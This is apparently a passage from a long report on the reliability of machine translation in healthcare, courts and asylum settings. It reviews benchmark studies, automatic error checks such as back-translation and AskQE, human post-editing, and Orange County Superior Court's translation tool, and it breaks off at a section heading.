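Choosing a leading language model over an older translation engine makes a large difference, but the choice among leading models matters much less. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) cites a general 2025 benchmark in which the best language models also beat DeepL and Google Translate in every language pair. The choice of system matters more for harder languages. Wu and colleagues' translator found little difference between the three systems in Vietnamese, but in Albanian one system produced no harmful texts and the other two produced two each.

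Customisation gave smaller and less reliable gains. A glossary helped in Hong Kong, and extra training on Swiss legal texts brought a smaller model close to o1 on headnotes, but in Seattle, adapting the system helped only with Vietnamese. Customisation also needs material that exists mainly for well-supported languages, so a short glossary is more realistic for a language like Somali. A Somali translator could choose standard terms for the hospital's 200 most common medicines and diagnoses in a few days, and the hospital could then test whether the system uses them.

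### How quickly results go out of date

A hospital manager who reads a new paper is often reading about products that people can no longer buy. Wu and colleagues tested their systems in September 2024 and published the results 19 months later, in April 2026. Xuan and Kit presented their work at a 2026 conference, and their best model was GPT-4o, from 2024. By November 2026, Tencent was comparing its own system with GPT-6.1 Sol. Seibold and colleagues were quicker, publishing less than nine months after DeepL produced the translations.

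Product names make changes in the software harder to see. The Google Translate in Taira's 2021 study is different software from the Google Translate of September 2024. DeepL doesn't publish a fixed version number for each request, so Seibold and colleagues could record only the date and the type of access. If DeepL changed its model the following week, nobody outside the company could say whether the 11% rate of poor ratings still applied.

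Current systems are probably better than these scores suggest, since newer models have generally improved on older ones. But that is a guess about averages, and a particular system may still confuse *Mehrsklerosierung* with multiple sclerosis. A high score from 2024 also doesn't guarantee that the vendor's next update will be as good.

The kinds of error that systems make seem to change more slowly than their error rates. Copilot and Google Translate had trouble with abbreviations in 2024, as did DeepL in 2026, and the leading models of 2025 failed on rare technical terms. If a study tested systems that are now more than a year old, a hospital could reasonably ignore its scores but still use its list of errors to choose test texts.

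### Where the evidence is missing

In the medical and legal tests described here, people did not grade any language model released in 2026. The newest models that specialists graded were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which translated work by a physician who died about 1,800 years ago. The results for modern hospital and court texts are older or come from automatic scores.

Most of the tests also covered translation out of English or between well-supported European languages. Public services need the opposite direction as well, when a patient describes symptoms or a witness gives a statement. The Romansh result suggests that this direction may be easier for the system. But real speakers use dialect, mix languages and leave sentences unfinished, and none of these studies tested such speech. None of them tracked what readers did with the translations either. A grader's rating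 of "potentially harmful" is therefore an expert's prediction, and some patients will have a relative who spots the mistake before it causes harm.

Asylum interviews combine nearly all of these gaps. The applicant may speak a variety of Dari for which there is little training text, the record contains names and dates that can't be inferred from context, and an official may decide the claim on one of them. The Swiss and Hong Kong results don't give an asylum office an error rate for these interviews. To measure one, the office would have to take past interviews it has permission to use, have two qualified Dari translators prepare and check an English record of each, and count how often the machine translation changed a fact the decision depended on.

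## Automatic checks for people who cannot read both languages

An asylum office can find out how often its translation system changes an important fact by having Dari translators grade a sample of interview records. But this doesn't identify which later records contain errors, and the officials who read those records don't know Dari. Software can check every translation as it is produced, without a bilingual person. An organisation could use such a check as a gate that passes some translations and holds the rest for a translator to review.

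In US health care, an automatic check can't replace the qualified translator that the federal rule requires, but it could show the translator where to look first. For texts that the rule doesn't cover, it may be the only realistic check.

### Scores against a human translation

The oldest automatic scores compare the machine's output with a reference, a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that the two share. chrF does the same with sequences of characters, so a different word ending lowers the score less. YiSi-1 uses a neural network to represent meaning as numbers, so that "doctor" and "physician" count as similar.

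How many words a translation shares with a reference translation is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. If the reference is "Do not take with milk", the output "Do take with milk" reverses the instruction even though every word in it appears in the reference. "Avoid milk when taking this" is correct but shares only the word "milk".

These scores can't be used to check new text because they require a professional translation for comparison, which a hospital would give to the patient if it had one. They are more useful after a vendor updates the system. If the hospital has kept the professional translations from its original test, it can run the same texts through the new version with little effort, and a sudden fall in the score is a warning to look more closely.

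*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic scoring systems with human judgments. Across the 14 language pairs that had reference translations, YiSi-1 did best on single passages. Given two translations of the same passage, it agreed with the human judge about which was better, or that they were equal, about 56% of the time. GPT-4.1, which scored translations without a reference, agreed 49% of the time. Agreement may be higher on ordinary texts, because the organisers chose difficult ones. GPT-4.1 was still one of the two best at ranking whole translation systems, because mistakes about single passages tend to cancel out over hundreds of them. A hospital could therefore sensibly use GPT-4.1 to choose between two translation products and still be unable to trust its score for one patient's page.

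### Learned quality estimation

Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a reference translation. Developers take a neural network that can already process many languages and train it on translations that people have scored, until its scores come close to theirs. Given a new original and its translation, the network then outputs a score. COMETKiwi, from 2022, is a widely used estimator. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* describes a more recent one, MetricX-25, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built at Google.

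An estimator can learn to predict people's scores from how natural the translation sounds. To test for this, Lavie and colleagues included a scorer that was given only the translation. On single passages it agreed with the human judges 49.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for COMETKiwi, which uses both texts. The version of MetricX-25 that works without references reached 52.4%. A scorer without the original can't detect that a "not" has disappeared, so it is worrying that an established estimator did no better. Lavie and colleagues also report that specially written test sentences exposed other weaknesses in automatic scorers, including a tendency to overrate fluent text unrelated to the original and poor agreement with people in low-resource languages.

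A score is also less informative when the translation system used a similar score to choose its output. Some systems generate many candidate translations and keep the one that an estimator rates highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may be biased towards such systems. The automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic at WMT25 was badly wrong. A buyer should therefore ask which estimator, if any, the product uses internally, and check the output with a different one.

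### Error marking by a language model

Professional graders often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlight each error and record its category, such as omission or grammar, and its severity. At WMT25, a minor error generally lowered the score by one point and a major error by five. In a simpler scheme, error span annotation (ESA), graders don't record categories, and they choose an overall score from 0 to 100.

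A language model can produce the same kind of list if its prompt contains the instructions. Developers can also train a model for the job, as Juraska and colleagues did with GemSpanEval, which marks errors with their severities and categories. Such a list is more useful to a translator than a single number because it shows where each suspected error is.

A points total can hide a dangerous error, as an average can, because five misplaced commas count as much as one missing "not". A hospital that uses error marking to decide which pages to release should therefore hold back any page with even one major error of meaning.

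The larger problem is that models miss errors. Lavie and colleagues found that automatic systems still had trouble locating errors precisely and judging their severity. The systems performed well below people, and their performance varied greatly between languages. Newer models are probably better, but a model checking a translation may miss an error for the same reason that the translation system made it. For example, the Czech sentence about the two nurses gives the checking model no more indication of which word matters than it gave the translation system.

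### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating the output back into the original language. A nurse who has machine-translated English instructions into Chinese can click a button and compare the new English with what she wrote. Unlike a score, back-translation lets her use her medical knowledge to decide whether a difference matters.

However, the nurse is judging two translations at once. If the English comes back wrong, the error may be in the second translation, and the Chinese may be fine. That wastes time but is fairly safe. It is more dangerous when the second translation hides an error in the first. For example, DeepL translated "to section you" using a Portuguese verb for cutting, which is likely to come back as "to section", exactly what the doctor typed. This would reassure the doctor even though the patient would read about being cut up.

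Carpuat and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and others in which back-translation increased people's confidence in a translation without improving the text they produced. A separate randomised experiment with doctors has tested whether back-translation helps in a hospital.

### Sixty-five doctors and 28 sentences

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from six real emergency discharge instructions into Chinese. They deliberately chose complex sentences and words with several meanings. Three bilingual doctors rated each translation for accuracy and clinical risk, and judged that nine of the 28 posed at least a moderate risk.

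The participants were 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. They first looked at each English sentence with its Chinese translation and decided, without help, whether they would give it to a patient who reads only Chinese. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they judged the same sentences again with one of two kinds of help, assigned at random:

- Thirty doctors saw a quality estimate in words. It said that the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it.
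- Thirty-five doctors saw a back-translation by Google Translate.

The main measure combined accuracy with confidence. A correct decision added the doctor's confidence rating divided by five to the score, and a wrong one subtracted the same amount, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. The average score, as a percentage, can range from −100 to 100. Quality estimation raised it from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation, it went from 7.9 to 8.6, a change that could easily be due to chance.

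On the dangerous translations, the result was the other way round. These are some of the sentences, with the share of doctors in each group who made the correct decision:

| English sentence, shortened | Risk of the Chinese | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and add one week of a third | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
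| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Quality estimation mainly helped doctors recognize when a translation was fine, while back-translation made them better at rejecting bad ones. When a check decides whether a translation can be used, rejecting bad translations matters more, because stopping a good one only takes up someone's time.

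The estimator's labels explain some of the mistakes. It gave two of the nine risky translations its top label, "consistent with the original". A hospital that accepted only translations with that label would have stopped the other seven risky ones, but also seven of the 19 that posed little or no risk. A hospital that rejected only translations with the bottom label would have stopped just two of the nine risky ones. The choice of cut-off therefore made more difference than many hospitals would expect from a product with a single accuracy figure.

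Doctors also had more confidence in the check that caught fewer dangerous errors. When asked how confident they would be using their tool in clinical work, the quality estimation group averaged 2.6 out of 5 and the back-translation group averaged 1.6. This is understandable, since a label looks authoritative while a garbled back-translation makes the whole system look bad. But it means a hospital shouldn't choose a check based on which one staff prefer.

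The experiment used one language pair, an older version of Google Translate and sentences chosen to cause errors. Current systems produce fewer garbled phrases, the errors that back-translation shows most clearly. Mehandru and colleagues asked the doctors to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to give the patient an imperfect translation.

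### Questions and answers

A busy nurse may overlook a difference between two long English paragraphs. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, developed a method that breaks the comparison into short questions. It works in four steps:

1. One language model lists the facts in the original sentence, and a classifier removes any that contradict it.
2. A second model writes questions about those facts, such as "How many tablets should I take?"
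3. That model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
4. Software compares the two answers.

The user can look at the answers side by side or read a single score. For $N$ questions, the score is the average similarity $D$ between the answer from the original, $A_{src}$, and the answer from the back-translation, $A_{bt}$:

$\text{AskQE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum D(A_{src}, A_{bt})$

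If the questions are about the dose and the timing, and only the answers about timing match, the score is around 0.5. A hospital should show the answers, because a different dose is much easier to interpret than a score of 0.5.

The method worked well on errors that a language model had inserted into translations of COVID-19 information. Translations with harmless spelling mistakes scored 0.82 on average, while those with changes of meaning scored 0.50. The difference was much smaller for real errors in biomedical translations, where translations with no marked error averaged 0.736 and those with a critical error averaged 0.688.

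Ki and colleagues then simulated a user who accepts or rejects these biomedical translations according to a score. Decisions based on AskQE matched the professional graders' verdict 75.75% of the time, against roughly 60% to 69% for the other automatic scores. But one of their simpler rules, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, still matched the verdict 74.19% of the time. AskQE wrote an average of 3.4 questions per passage, so this rule can have rejected very little, and most of the translations must have been acceptable. Accepting nearly all of them was therefore less than two points worse than AskQE's best result, and better than using any of the other scores.

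AskQE can also fail in the same way as back-translation, because it checks a back-translation rather than the foreign text itself. Ki and colleagues expect a good system to add errors when translating back rather than mask existing ones. The Portuguese example suggests this is too optimistic for words with several meanings. AskQE also has trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small", and it can't find errors that none of its questions cover.

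### Deciding whether to share a translation

The same three researchers tested these checks on people in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant saw 20 translations, half of them safe, and decided whether each one was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four kinds of help.

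| Help | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.22 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.06 |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.11 |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.89 |

All the checks except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions. Highlighting a Spanish word is of little use to someone who can't read Spanish. The question table helped most, though its lead over back-translation could be due to chance.

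The explanations deserve the most caution because people trusted them more than back-translation, yet changed a right answer to a wrong one nearly twice as often when using them. An explanation gives the reader a conclusion but little to check it against if it is wrong, while back-translation at least gives the reader two versions of the same English sentence to compare. The explanations came from Llama-3 70B, an older model, and a current one would probably explain errors more accurately.

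Even with the question table, people misjudged nearly one translation in four, compared with about half if they had guessed. Every group except the one given explanations was significantly better at recognising safe translations than unsafe ones. The errors were again planted, so real ones may be harder to spot. These checks can help a careful sender, but they don't enable a nurse to approve a medication page alone.

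### When the reader gets only the translation

The people in those experiments wrote or understood the original. A patient or a tenant usually gets only the translation, and a back-translation into English does not help them. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied readers in that position. The 452 participants were visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C.

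Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the museum. They read her Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. The English translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which matched a picture of sticky notes on a wall.

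Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all kinds of errors. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. Those with no Spanish didn't reliably notice either problem, even when the English was as odd as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". Misleading errors led people with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often.

Many of the museum visitors did not assume the translation was right, but relied on it because they had no way to judge it and nothing else to go on. A printed warning that the text "may contain errors" provides neither. Xiao and colleagues also found that visitors reconsidered their future use of the tool after an error had misled them. However, the museum's software showed visitors after every choice whether they had been right, while a patient who has misread a dose gets no such feedback.

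### Whether a higher score means that people succeed

All these scores are meant to predict how a grader would rate the translation, but a court or a hospital wants to know whether its readers will do the right thing. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) compared the two directly.

In one task, native speakers of Arabic, Russian and Romanian read translations of 360 short English texts, each about one person, and counted the people mentioned. If a translation switches from "she" to "he" halfway through, a reader may think it describes two people. The model EuroLLM 22B had an average quality estimation score of 83.4, slightly above Gemma 3 12B's 82.5, but readers counted correctly in only 78% of EuroLLM's translations, compared with 88% of Gemma's. An office that chose EuroLLM for its higher score would have misled nearly twice as many readers.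 Such a mistake can decide an asylum claim. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of applications that officials rejected after software turned "I" into "we", which made one applicant look like several.

The other task was a version of Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven countries negotiate. AI agents played all seven, some in English and the rest in German, French or Arabic, with a translation model between them. Mohammed and colleagues looked for types of error in the messages from 75 games and compared them with the quality scores and the games' outcomes. Opening a translation with chatter such as "here is the translation" correlated strongly with lower quality scores (−0.93) but hardly at all with how well the players coordinated. In 46 cases, the translation model turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Those reversals barely correlated with the quality score (0.08), but games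 with more of them tended to have more conflicts between players (0.34).

The correlation of 0.34 is modest, the translation models were fairly small, and AI agents in a game may react differently from people. Still, the game gives clear reason to be wary of average scores, because the estimator lowered the score sharply for a harmless preamble but hardly changed it when a promise to disarm became a promise to arm. If an organisation wants to know whether patients will take the right dose, Mohammed and colleagues' approach suggests asking speakers of the language to read the translation and say what dose they would take.

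### Predicting trouble from the original

Software can also check a text for likely translation problems before anyone translates it. *Predicting Errors in Google Translations of Online Health Information* (Ji, Bouillon and Seligman, 2023) examined 185 English articles about infectious diseases, translated into Chinese with Google Translate in May 2021. Two trained native speakers compared the output with published human translations and found serious errors of meaning in 89 of the articles (48%). Google Translate had changed an instruction not to handle items that might carry an infected person's blood into an instruction not to dispose of them. It had also changed advice against eating raw or undercooked bat and monkey meat into advice against eating it raw or cooked.

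The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the English alone whether an article's translation would contain such an error. It used 135 features, such as sentence length, the number of long words and the subjects the words belong to. That is a lot for 185 articles, and the classifier improved only after the researchers removed many of the features. Ji and colleagues propose human review for any text with a predicted chance of error above 50%. That limit is far too high for a hospital. If 100 leaflets each had a 40% chance of a serious error, none would be reviewed and about 40 would contain one.

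A prediction based on the original text also can't show whether a particular translation is safe, because good and bad translations of the same sentence get the same prediction. It is more useful for rewriting the original. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work by Khoong and others, which linked harmful errors to long, hard-to-read sentences, unexplained medical terms and abbreviations, spelling and grammar mistakes, and colloquial English. A nurse can fix these without knowing Chinese, and a program that underlines them while she types could prevent errors that a later check might miss.

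### Turning a score into a gate

An automatic check that decides whether to release a translation must give a yes-or-no answer. WMT (2026) introduced a competition task in which software decides whether a passage is free of errors. A passage counts as error-free if human graders give it at least 85 out of 100 and mark no errors, including errors of style. Graders often mark errors even in human translations, so a check that enforced this strict standard perfectly could reject much of a good translator's work.

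The system in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses a language model to mark errors in three passes, merges the results and accepts a segment only if no error is left. In *Pterodactyl*, another entry, Garland and Berger (2026) have GPT-5.4 score each segment without listing errors, then use a threshold to decide whether to accept it. Raising the threshold catches more bad translations but also rejects more good ones.

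The best threshold for one set of texts may be wrong for the next. WMT tells participants not to reuse its limit of 85 on scores from other sources without checking it. Garland and Berger would rather have a system that works nearly as well over a range of thresholds than one that does slightly better at a single threshold. They had human grades for only two language pairs. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they made practice material by inserting random errors into text. They admit to the "cardinal sin" of extrapolating from data that may not be representative, and note that real users could adapt the system to their own texts and languages.

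Suppose a hospital has 1,000 translated sections, 70 of which contain a harmful error. Its error detector flags 80% of the harmful sections (the sensitivity) and passes 90% of the others (the specificity).

- It flags 56 of the 70 harmful sections and misses 14.
- It also flags 93 of the 930 harmless ones, so it flags 149 in all.
- Of the 851 sections that pass, 14 are harmful, or 1.6%.

A translator who corrects every section this detector flags reads 15% of the text and removes 80% of the harmful errors. If documents average 4.4 sections, as in Seattle, and errors occur independently, about 6% of documents would still contain a harmful error, down from 27%. For 600 families a year, that is about 36 families.

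Accuracy is a misleading way to describe such a detector. A program that passes everything is right about 93% of these sections, while the detector is right about only 89%. WMT therefore ranks entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$\text{MCC} = \dfrac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful sections flagged (56), $TN$ the harmless ones passed (837), $FP$ the harmless ones flagged (93) and $FN$ the harmful ones missed (14). The detector scores 0.50, and the program that passes everything counts as 0.

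The same detector gives very different protection depending on the translations it checks. The last three rows use the shares of flawed machine-translated sections that graders found in Seattle.

| Harmful sections per 1,000 | Flagged | Harmful ones missed | Harmful share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 70 (Spanish) | 149 | 14 | 1.6% |
| 520 (Chinese) | 464 | 104 | 19% |
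| 920 (Somali) | 744 | 184 | 72% |

An automatic check can reduce the risk of using a good translation system, but it can't make a bad one usable. In Somali, nearly three quarters of the sections that passed would be harmful, and the real figure would probably be higher because detectors also tend to be weaker in low-resource languages.

Stopping anything that either of two detectors flags can catch more errors, but the gain is limited because detectors usually make related mistakes. AskQE relies on a back-translation, so an error that the back-translation repairs gets past both AskQE and back-translation, and two language models may misread the same ambiguous word. If their mistakes were unrelated, two detectors like this one would together miss only about three of the 70 Spanish errors, while flagging about 244 sections. Quality estimation and back-translation are a more promising pair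 because they helped Mehandru's doctors in different ways, but the experiment didn't test them together.

A hospital also has to measure the detector's sensitivity itself, by running it on sections that translators have graded. A useful estimate requires more errors than most tests contain. Seattle's Spanish test had only 10 flawed machine-translated sections, and a detector that caught eight of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The hospital could plant errors in good translations to get a larger sample, but the AskQE results suggest that planted errors are much easier to detect than those that translation systems make.

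## Human review and other safeguards

Automatic checks can hold back a suspect translation, but they can't repair it. Repairs require human review, also called post-editing, in which a qualified translator compares the machine's draft with the original and corrects it before anyone uses it. Official guidance for US hospitals and courts relies heavily on review. But reviewers miss many errors, so an organisation also needs ways to give them less text to check and to find out what they missed.

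### Who can review a translation

A reviewer has to write both languages well, and people who speak them well can't always do that. Interpreters work mainly with speech, so a court that asks them to correct documents should test their writing too. California offers its interpreter certification exam in 14 languages, including Spanish, Vietnamese and Eastern Armenian, according to Orange County Superior Court. The state has no certification exam for Somali, Nepali or Dari, so proof of skill is hard to find in some of the languages that machines translate worst.

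Reviewers also need to know the subject, or be able to ask someone who does. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) compared how two groups of reviewers corrected abstracts of language technology papers that three systems, including DeepL, had translated from English into French. One group had 16 experts in the subject, and the other had four people drawn from translators, linguists, and teachers and students of translation. Minder and colleagues then marked the errors in 24 texts that both groups had corrected.

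| | Subject experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages in the drafts | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left untouched | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New errors in passages that were right | 33 | 26 |

The researchers encouraged the experts to edit their own papers, an advantage no hospital reviewer will have. The experts chose better terms, but the translators stayed closer to the original meaning, and omissions were among the experts' most frequent errors. A hospital would therefore do well to have a translator review the page and a pharmacist or nurse answer the translator's questions about terms.

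### How many errors get past them

Both groups improved the drafts, raising the average score from 62 out of 100 to 87 for the experts and 78 for the translators. But a translation could still contain nearly half of its original faults after a translator had approved it. The hypothetical acceptance rule for the Armenian discharge instructions assumed that reviewers catch nine out of ten harmful errors, which would leave 6 patients a year with a harmful error in their instructions. That number would rise to about 17 if reviewers caught errors at the experts' rate, and about 27 at the translators' rate.

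Those figures are probably too pessimistic for dangerous errors. The count includes trivial flaws, which a trained editor may choose to leave, and the study is small. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and changed numbers, in texts for professional translators to correct. For most of these errors, at least two of three professionals changed the passage containing the error.

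Reviewers seem to have the most trouble with errors that look plausible. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in a children's emergency department where doctors checked discharge documents drafted by a language model. The doctors removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the patient's record, but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a count of edits would have made the checking look thorough. The model was drafting, not translating, but translation systems also get abbreviations wrong, and a wrong expansion can look just as plausible in another language.

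A hospital can test its own reviewers in the same way. Once the reviewers have agreed to such tests, it can plant a few errors in drafts, count how many they correct, and remove the rest before any patient sees the page. It can also have a second translator recheck a random sample of approved pages.

Some official guidance calls for a routine second check. Language Access Advocates' *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter to the state's court administrators, cites a May 2026 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, which recommends that stakeholders or a qualified proofreader also check translations. If two translators each missed 37% of the errors, independently of each other, only 14% would be missed by both. In practice the share would be higher, because the second reader is likely to overlook a fluent mistake that the first overlooked.

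### What reviewers do, and how long it takes

*LangMark* (2025), a collection of corrected machine translations, includes instructions for its professional editors to compare each machine draft with the original, keep as much of the draft as possible, and correct word order, grammar and any term that is wrong, inconsistent or not the one the client prefers.

Keeping the draft saves time, but it is also the method's main weakness. A translator who starts from a blank page has to decide what each sentence means, while an editor may simply accept the meaning already in the draft. For example, an editor who sees "multiple sclerosis" in the draft may read on without thinking about the original word, *Mehrsklerosierung*. Reviewers of high-stakes texts should therefore read each original sentence before the draft. They should also check every name, number, date, negation and "left" or "right" separately,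 and make sure that no sentence is missing.

Light editing, which corrects only the meaning, is riskier than full editing. *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach* tested both on survey questions. In German, lightly edited translations had significantly more errors than human translations, while fully edited ones did not. In Russian, neither kind differed significantly from human translation. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that full editing is as good as human translation, but the German result is enough reason not to use light editing for text about medicines or legal rights.

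Review time varies widely from person to person. Sarti and colleagues logged 24 translators as they corrected medical abstracts and social media posts in Italian or Dutch. Individual speed affected editing time more than any help from the software. The fastest Dutch editors got through more than 300 characters of the original a minute. At that pace, the median discharge instruction in the Seattle test, 243 words or roughly 1,500 characters, would take about 5 minutes, and someone working at a third of the speed would take 15. Translating it from scratch at about 300 words an hour would take about 50 minutes.

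Reviewing a machine draft would therefore save 35 to 45 minutes of work per page, but the Armenian-speaking patient waits two days for a written translation, presumably mostly for a translator to become free. Putting machine drafts in the same queue would hardly shorten the wait. A hospital that pays a remote reviewer to be on call could have the page ready before the patient leaves.

A very fast review can also be a warning sign. In earlier research, hurried graders marked far fewer errors than unhurried ones, so a reviewer who approves a medication page in 40 seconds has probably not compared it with the original.

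### Orange County's system

Orange County Superior Court, which serves 3.2 million people in southern California, built its own translation tool after trying several others and finding that many handled court terms badly. The Court Application for Translation (CAT) began with Spanish and Vietnamese, the languages the court's users most often need after English. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* describes the original version as Microsoft's Azure translator with extra training on the court's own forms and notices, and on legal glossaries from the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts. Runyon's *AI in court translation* says that CAT runs behind the court's firewall and that its reviewers sign confidentiality agreements.

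The court planned three phases, starting with educational leaflets and video scripts, where an error is unlikely to decide a case. Between October 2024 and April 2025, certified Spanish and Vietnamese professionals reviewed 113 translated sections.

| Reviewers' verdict | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate with no changes | 80% | 57% |
| Minor corrections | 17% | 39% |
| Major errors | 3% | 4% |

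These are the court's own figures, and the court hired the reviewers. If the 113 sections cover both languages together, only about four had major errors, which is too few to say whether Vietnamese was more dangerous than Spanish. The difference in minor corrections is much clearer, and Cyberjustice Laboratory attributes it to a shortage of good Vietnamese training material. BLEU, the automatic score that counts shared words, was only slightly lower for Vietnamese (63.7) than for Spanish (66.2), so a court that relied on BLEU alone would have badly underestimated the work its Vietnamese reviewers faced.

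The court also included a 300-page handbook to test how well CAT handled long documents. The system had trouble keeping the structure and wording consistent, which a test on short leaflets would not have revealed.

By September 2025 the court was describing CAT as running on a large language model. *Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), a set of slides by two of the court's senior managers, reports a comparison in which a certified Spanish translator scored the language model and the older Azure version without knowing which was which. The language model averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Azure 2.80. The scale ran from "incoherent" to "fluent and natural", so it measured how well the Spanish read, not whether the translation was accurate. The 80% figure seems to describe the Azure version.

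The second phase covered reports in juvenile dependency cases, in which a court decides whether a child is safe with their parents. The reports often exceed 100 pages, and interpreters had been translating them aloud from the English text, which took three to four hours per report. The court planned to begin in mid-September 2025 in one courtroom, with one type of report, after a presentation to the people involved. But it ran critically short of interpreters, and on 21 August it introduced CAT in every dependency courtroom for every report.

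That was a large jump in risk. If CAT made major errors in 3% of sections, as it had on the Spanish leaflets, a report of 30 sections would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one. Sanchez and Howard mention quality checks during development, but they give no accuracy results for these reports and don't describe a reviewer checking each one before a parent reads it. They list what the court learned after the launch, including limits on pages and capacity and the need for "critical testing" and staff training. The court might have learned the same things from a month-long trial in one courtroom, with fewer families involved. But without CAT, the parents' hearings that August may have been postponed, and a long delay can also harm a child.

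Blanca Escobedo, the court's deputy chief operations officer, told a webinar in May 2025 that CAT had led to "a reduction in translation expenditures" and much faster turnaround. The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* and the State Justice Institute's *Navigating AI in Court Translation* repeat these benefits, but neither gives an amount. Escobedo spoke three months before the court used CAT for juvenile reports, so any savings came from leaflets and scripts, which the court had previously sent to an outside company. Another court can't tell from this whether CAT still saves money after paying reviewers and developers.

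### Having less to review

Four other safeguards prevent errors before a reviewer sees the text, or keep the machine away from text it handles badly.

| Safeguard | Errors it stops | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Professionally translated phrases and forms | Errors in wording that never changes | The English form is newer than its translation |
| Plainer originals | Misread abbreviations, idioms and long sentences | Two English speakers explain the same line differently |
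| Glossaries and customisation | Wrong or inconsistent terms | The approved term turns up where it makes no sense |
| Limits by language and text type | Use in languages or on texts where the system failed its test | Staff turn to their own phones |

Standard wording is the cheapest of these because a translator does the work only once. The Judicial Council of California (2026) calls statewide standard forms central to using translation money efficiently, since local courts can adapt them at little or no cost. It also makes a committee responsible for updating existing translations. Without someone responsible for updates, a court can easily change a deadline in the English form and leave the old one in the Korean version.

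Reusing approved sentences helps only where texts repeat. *Technology for Large-Scale Translation of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a small test of software that suggests earlier translations of the same sentence, found that the software made updating existing guidelines significantly faster but had no apparent benefit for new ones. Translation quality did not improve. A mistake in a stored sentence will reappear in every document that uses it, so the stored sentences deserve the most careful review.

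A hospital can have its riskiest instructions translated by a person in advance. A nurse then picks "take ___ tablets ___ times a day" from a menu and adds only the two numbers, so no machine translation is needed. The translator should know that numbers will go into the gaps, because the form of a noun can depend on the number. In Polish, two tablets are *tabletki* and five are *tabletek*. Writing the line as "Tablets: 5" avoids the problem. Menus work less well in conversation, because a police officer can use one to ask a question in Spanish and still be unable to understand the answer.

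Making the original text plainer helps human reviewers as well as machines. In the note "d/c aspirin 5d pre-op", for example, "d/c" can mean "discontinue" or "discharge", while "Stop taking aspirin 5 days before your operation" has only one meaning. The person who wrote the note should do the rewriting. If a language model expands the abbreviations instead, the trial in the children's emergency department suggests that doctors will overlook most of its mistakes, and the translation will reproduce the wrong instruction. Even when the original is plain, a translation system can still drop the word "not".

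Glossaries specify which translation of a term the system or the reviewer should use. They would probably help most with terminology errors, which made up 36% to 46% of the machine errors in Minder and colleagues' study. But a glossary can also cause errors. If a hospital's list always translates "discharge" as leaving hospital, "call us if you notice discharge from the wound" will become nonsense or, worse, a plausible sentence with the wrong meaning. Entries therefore need an example of use, and graders should retest the system after every change to the list. Customised systems are likely to use specialist terms more reliably, and they let an organisation control its data. Spulak recommends that courts consider them, but quotes the American Translators Association's warning that their output still needs human review.

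Test results should determine where machine translation may be used. Spulak wants each court's policy to name the permitted languages and settings, and to state whether staff must first try to find a human interpreter. An organisation can enforce part of this by removing languages that failed testing from the software. If Somali failed, for example, a clerk would not be able to select it. But a clerk who also has no interpreter to call will probably open a free app instead, and the court will lose control over both confidentiality and translation quality.

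### What the affected person is owed

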